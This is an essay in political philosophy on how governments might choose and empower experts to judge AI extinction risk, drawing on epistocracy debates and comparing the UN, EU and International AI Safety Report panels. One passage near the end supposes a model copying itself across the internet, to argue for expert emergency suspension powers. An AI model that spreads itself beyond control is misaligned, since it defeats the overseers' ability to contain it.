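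The comparison with judges and central bankers has a similar weakness. Lawyers disagree about many cases but largely agree about what a legal education should contain. Economists disagree about interest rates, but everyone can see within a few years whether prices rose much faster than the central bank intended. In the United States, the president nominates the central bank's governors, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change the bank's powers. An AI council could have the same political controls, but it would lack the agreed training and the visible results.

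Brennan says that how unjust an exam is depends on how well it separates the competent from the incompetent, and on how strong the evidence is that it does so. By that standard, a law ranking AI specialists above superforecasters, or the reverse, would be more unjust than a voting age, because nobody has shown which group is better at judging extinction risk.

Brennan suggests trying a voting exam in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire, before extending it. A small trial is a sensible way to find out whether political parties would capture the exam, which he thinks is a real danger. A trial of an AI veto council would be much less informative, because after five years people could count the projects it had stopped and estimate the lost income, but they couldn't tell whether it had prevented an extinction.

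The competence principle still has some force for AI. A minister who appoints an old friend as AI adviser without checking what he knows acts rather like the doctor with the soup, even if the friend turns out to be right. The principle therefore supports consulting widely and recording the reasons for a decision. It may also support removing plainly incompetent people from an expert body, in line with Brennan's anti-authority tenet. But careful members of both groups would remain, and the principle doesn't determine which of them should prevail.

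### Disagreement as an argument against expert rule

Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, goes further than Estlund and denies that superior political judgement exists. He contrasts politics with flying, where passengers agree that they want to arrive safely and pilots know how to get them there. In politics people have several goals and must trade them off. They disagree about what a goal such as equality means in practice, and often nobody knows which policy would achieve it. Free trade may make England and Portugal richer on average while ruining English wine makers, and nobody can use economics to work out whether the gain outweighs the loss.

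Reiss is also sceptical about identifying the experts. Economists belong to rival schools, which have their own journals and conferences and are often associated with particular political views. Members of one school may not regard members of another as contributing to the same subject. Reiss concludes that nobody can judge an economist's expertise independently of theoretical and political convictions, and that social science experts "need to be kept in check, not given more power".

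His point about conflicting goals is weaker for human extinction from AI, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it applies again when avoiding extinction means giving up something else people want. For example, knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle whether to delay new medicines for ten years to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, because that is partly a moral question. His point about rival schools applies more directly, since the groups in the AI dispute publish in different places and trust different kinds of reasoning.

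Reiss also relies on the poor record of the experts in Tetlock's early study. But the superforecasters' later results show that some people have superior judgement about near-term political events, though this may not extend to AI catastrophe.

Gibbons (2021) replies in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* that some politically useful facts are uncontroversial even if social science is controversial, such as who holds office, what a candidate proposes, and how the government spends its money. If any disagreement at all made a fact controversial, he says, the shape of the Earth would be controversial too. A "minimal epistocracy" could give more power to people who know these basic facts. Gibbons accepts that, if social science is as contested as Reiss thinks, this version gives up on empowering specialists. For AI, a test of basic facts might cover which laws apply to AI companies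 or what a published survey found. Both of the tournament's groups could pass it easily, so it wouldn't help to choose between them.

In *Power without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argues more broadly that anyone who tries to solve social problems through policy needs four kinds of knowledge: which problems are real and important, what causes them, which measures would work, and whether those measures would do more harm than good. For example, a legislature that wants to limit the computing power used to train AI models has to know whether large training runs are dangerous and why. It also has to predict whether developers would obey, move abroad or find methods that need less computing, and whether the limit would do more harm than good. Friedman thinks such predictions are unreliable because people respond to policies according to their own ideas, which differ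 from person to person and are hard for others to know.

Disagreement among experts makes this worse. At least some of them must be wrong, and the people choosing between them lack the knowledge to tell which. Friedman's criticism applies to democratic governments as well as epistocratic ones, since both try to solve social problems. He would rather give people more opportunities to leave arrangements that don't suit them, and enough money to do so. His criticism applies to AI much better than his solution does, because nobody can leave a world in which AI is killing everyone.

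### Judging experts by public criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about ordinary people. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a basic education and access to the internet can judge which scientists to trust by their expertise, their honesty and how responsibly they argue. Citizens can then check whether the trustworthy scientists agree. Her main example is global warming, for which she thinks the evidence about whom to trust is easy to find.

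Her test of expertise ranks people with no scientific training lowest, followed by scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the relevant field, active researchers in it, and its recognised leaders. A citizen can use this ranking for climate change because climate science is a recognisable field with recognised leaders. For AI catastrophe, the citizen must first decide which field is relevant. If it is machine learning, Hinton and LeCun both rank at the top, and they disagree. If it is AI safety, people who took the danger seriously enough to study it rank higher. Superforecasters would come near the bottom in either case, however accurate their past forecasts.

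The honesty criteria work better. Citizens can look for conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading quotations without understanding the technical dispute. They can also check for what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality, which includes repeating a refuted claim without answering the critics who refuted it. That test could disqualify some prominent people in the AI dispute, but probably not the careful members of either group. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side had replies to the other's main arguments.

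Another of her warning signs is avoiding peer review, in which other specialists check research before a journal publishes it. That sign is misleading for AI, because researchers on all sides post work online before review, AI companies publish safety findings on their own websites, and much of the early work on AI catastrophe appeared on internet forums. Some of it was careless, but a citizen can't tell which work was careless from where it was published. Forecasters don't normally submit their forecasts to peer review either, since they expect to check them against events.

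Anderson shows how citizens can recognise an existing consensus among trustworthy experts. Her method relies mainly on that consensus to settle the climate question, and there is no such consensus on AI. Her criteria could still help a government exclude dishonest candidates from an expert body.

### Is the field too narrow?

Estlund's second objection to giving educated people extra votes, usually called the demographic objection, is that they may know more but also share hidden biases that outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. Researchers can adjust for known factors such as race, class and gender, but in the Cato Unbound exchange he says it would be hasty to assume there are no others left to discover. He doesn't have to show that such a bias exists, because the claim that educated people would rule better isn't acceptable to everyone if a reasonable citizen could suspect one.

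Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing people for their observed competence can produce a biased group. An invented example shows one way this could happen with AI. Suppose a government tests 400 worried candidates and 400 unworried ones on the AI safety literature, and 80% of the worried candidates pass but only 40% of the others do. Two-thirds of the chosen experts (320 of 480) will be worried, even if the two groups of candidates were equally good at judging the risk.

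Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that their own field depends too heavily on what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the hope that technology will greatly improve human nature with the views that the best outcome has the most total wellbeing and that our effects on the far future matter most. They also argue that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't define a danger that affects all of humanity. They want the field to use a wider range of methods and values, and to give the public more say in which risks are acceptable.

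One reply is that people can fear extinction without holding these views, since it would kill everyone alive today. In a 2023 paper, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even when it counts only the present generation. The surveys of machine learning researchers also show that concern about AI extends well beyond this group.

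A second reply is that widening a group doesn't necessarily make its estimates more accurate. The public's estimates of extinction depended so heavily on the answer format that combining them with the experts' might only add noise.

These replies justify the field's interest in extinction better than they justify letting specialists decide what counts as a catastrophe. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include a future in which people live comfortably for millions of years but never achieve much. Whether to make sacrifices now to avoid that future is a question of values, and Cremer and Kemp are right that specialists have no special claim to answer such questions for everyone else.

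### How four bodies choose their members

Public bodies have had to choose experts even though philosophers have not agreed on who may choose them. Of the four main examples, three are official and one, the LEAP panel, is a research project.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

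| Body | Who chooses | Expertise sought | Ties to AI companies | Formal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel, and the chair leads a team of independent writers | Research on AI or its effects | Companies can comment on drafts, but the writers control the text | Summarises the evidence without recommending policies |
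| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | AI and related fields, with a balance of regions and of men and women | Members disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an affiliation | Publishes reports that inform policy but don't prescribe it |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission selects members after an open call | Up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests | Advises regulators and can warn them about dangerous models |
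| LEAP | The Forecasting Research Institute recruits members | Work in computing, economics, industry or policy, with separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public | Company staff can take part | None |

#### Who appoints them

The UN panel has the broadest political backing, since the General Assembly voted on its membership. But the United States voted against it, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Approval by many governments also doesn't imply approval by both sides of the expert dispute. A panel's members could come from 40 countries and still all think extinction is unlikely, or all think it is likely.

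The official bodies also overlap in membership. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and is a member of the UN panel. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion about catastrophe, a government shouldn't count that as two independent findings.

#### What counts as expertise

The AI Act's emphasis on technical knowledge suits a panel that examines particular models, but it would be a poor basis for judging the overall risk of extinction, because it favours people who understand how a model behaves over people who study governments, wars or epidemics. The UN panel draws more readily on people outside computer science, including Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had the economist Daron Acemoglu among its senior advisers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree sharply about how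 dangerous AI is.

None of the three official bodies reserves places for people with scored forecasting records. An individual superforecaster might still qualify in another way, but the groups in the 2022 tournament wouldn't have equal access. LEAP is the only one of the four that includes superforecasters as a separate group. It could easily supply forecasts to the official bodies without having any formal power.

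#### Conflicts of interest

The EU has the strictest independence rule because its panel may have to report on a company's model, and nobody who works for that company or a competitor should be a member. But the people who know most about unreleased models often work for the companies that make them, so the rule excludes them. An independence rule can also affect the balance of opinion on extinction risk, even though that isn't its subject or purpose. The EU's rule would probably exclude LeCun, who is sceptical of the risk, because of his company, but not Hinton.

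For a body that only summarises evidence, it may be better to let company staff give evidence and comment on drafts while independent members write the conclusions. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this arrangement.

#### Recording dissent

The International AI Safety Report describes where its contributors disagree. This is more useful than a vague statement that everyone could sign, but it doesn't show how many contributors hold each view. LEAP publishes the spread of its members' forecasts and some of their written reasons, so readers can tell whether a median of 10% reflects broad agreement or two opposing camps.

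An official panel could publish an agreed text next to the full spread of its members' probabilities. To limit anchoring, each member would give a probability privately before the panel's first discussion. A minority would also have the right to publish its own explanation.

### Advising and ruling

An advisory body is useful as long as it knows something its listeners don't. A body with a veto has to meet a higher standard, because its judgement replaces everyone else's. People need reason to think it will decide better than a legislature that has heard the same evidence. Estlund would add that this reason must be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

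Suppose a legislature would judge AI policies correctly 55% of the time on its own. It can consult two panels, one right 65% of the time and the other 55%, but it doesn't know which is which. If it picks one at random and obeys it, it will be right 60% of the time. If it forms its own view, hears both panels and follows the majority of the three opinions, it will be right about 62% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Obeying a panel is the best of these options only if the legislature can identify the better one, in which case it would be right 65% of the time.

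*Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument that doesn't rely on Estlund's acceptability requirement. An expert's authority is supposed to compensate for other people's unreliable judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't bring back much the same problem. With AI catastrophe it probably would, because officials who can't judge the risk also can't judge which expert to obey, so they would make their mistakes in choosing an expert instead of a policy.

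Elected governments can give experts power without permanently ranking citizens. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that representative democracy, which they count as a form of epistocracy, avoids both the objection from disagreement and the demographic objection. Voters choose representatives, who can appoint experts, and no law gives some citizens' votes more weight. Brennan's central bank example is also limited as evidence, because a legislature can take back a decision it has delegated to experts, while citizens who fail a voting exam have lost part of their power to reverse any decision.

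Advice and rule differ in degree. Under the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. This gives the panel more influence than an annual report would, but it only requires people to believe that the panel's suspicions are worth checking. A mistaken alert would take up some of the regulators' time and cause the company some trouble, which is less serious than a mistaken veto that could deprive everyone of a useful product.

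Even without any change in the law, an advisory panel can effectively make policy if a minister always follows its advice because she has no way to question it. Voters may then not know whom to blame. A legislature can reduce this danger by hearing from at least two separately chosen panels and requiring ministers to explain their decisions in their own words.

In an emergency, there is a case for letting experts do more than advise. If a model is copying itself across the internet, waiting for a parliamentary debate could be disastrous. A legislature could let an expert body suspend a model for 30 days, with only elected officials able to extend the suspension. Even people who think extinction is very unlikely might accept this, because such a model could do serious damage without killing everyone. The legislature would need to define the power narrowly, or the body could impose a permanent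 ban through a series of short suspensions.

### What a defensible procedure would contain

A procedure for choosing experts on AI catastrophe should let people on different sides take part without first agreeing on who is right. Several of its parts already exist in the four bodies:

1. **Several nominators.** Machine learning societies, AI safety organisations, forecasting organisations and academies in other relevant fields would each nominate some members. An elected legislature would set the number of places for each and could change it later.
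2. **Expertise matched to questions.** Members would qualify for particular parts of the problem, such as evaluating models or predicting how governments respond, and the panel would publish each member's area.
3. **Disclosure with limited exclusion.** Members would declare their funding, shares and employment. They would stay out of decisions about particular companies in which they had an interest, but could still contribute to general discussions.
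4. **Separate estimates.** Each member would give probabilities and reasons before discussion and again afterwards. The panel would publish both sets.
5. **A public role in questions of value.** Citizens chosen by lottery could hear the evidence and report which costs and risks they would accept. They wouldn't have to estimate the chance of extinction.
6. **Fixed terms and review.** Members would also forecast nearer events, and the legislature would look at the results before renewing the panel.

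The number of places each nominator gets still affects the outcome. If safety organisations filled 10 of 15 places, the panel's median would probably be close to theirs. But if an advisory panel publishes every estimate, readers can recalculate the median with different weights, so the panel's composition matters much less than the veto council's would. The panel could also publish a separate median for each nominator's members.

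Some people would still object to the choice of nominators. A sceptic might say that AI safety organisations exist only because their founders believed in the danger, and a worried specialist might say that forecasting organisations have no relevant experience. A legislature can't answer either complaint without taking a side on how to recognise expertise, but it can include both kinds of organisation as nominators, keep the final decision itself, and change the arrangement if voters want it to.
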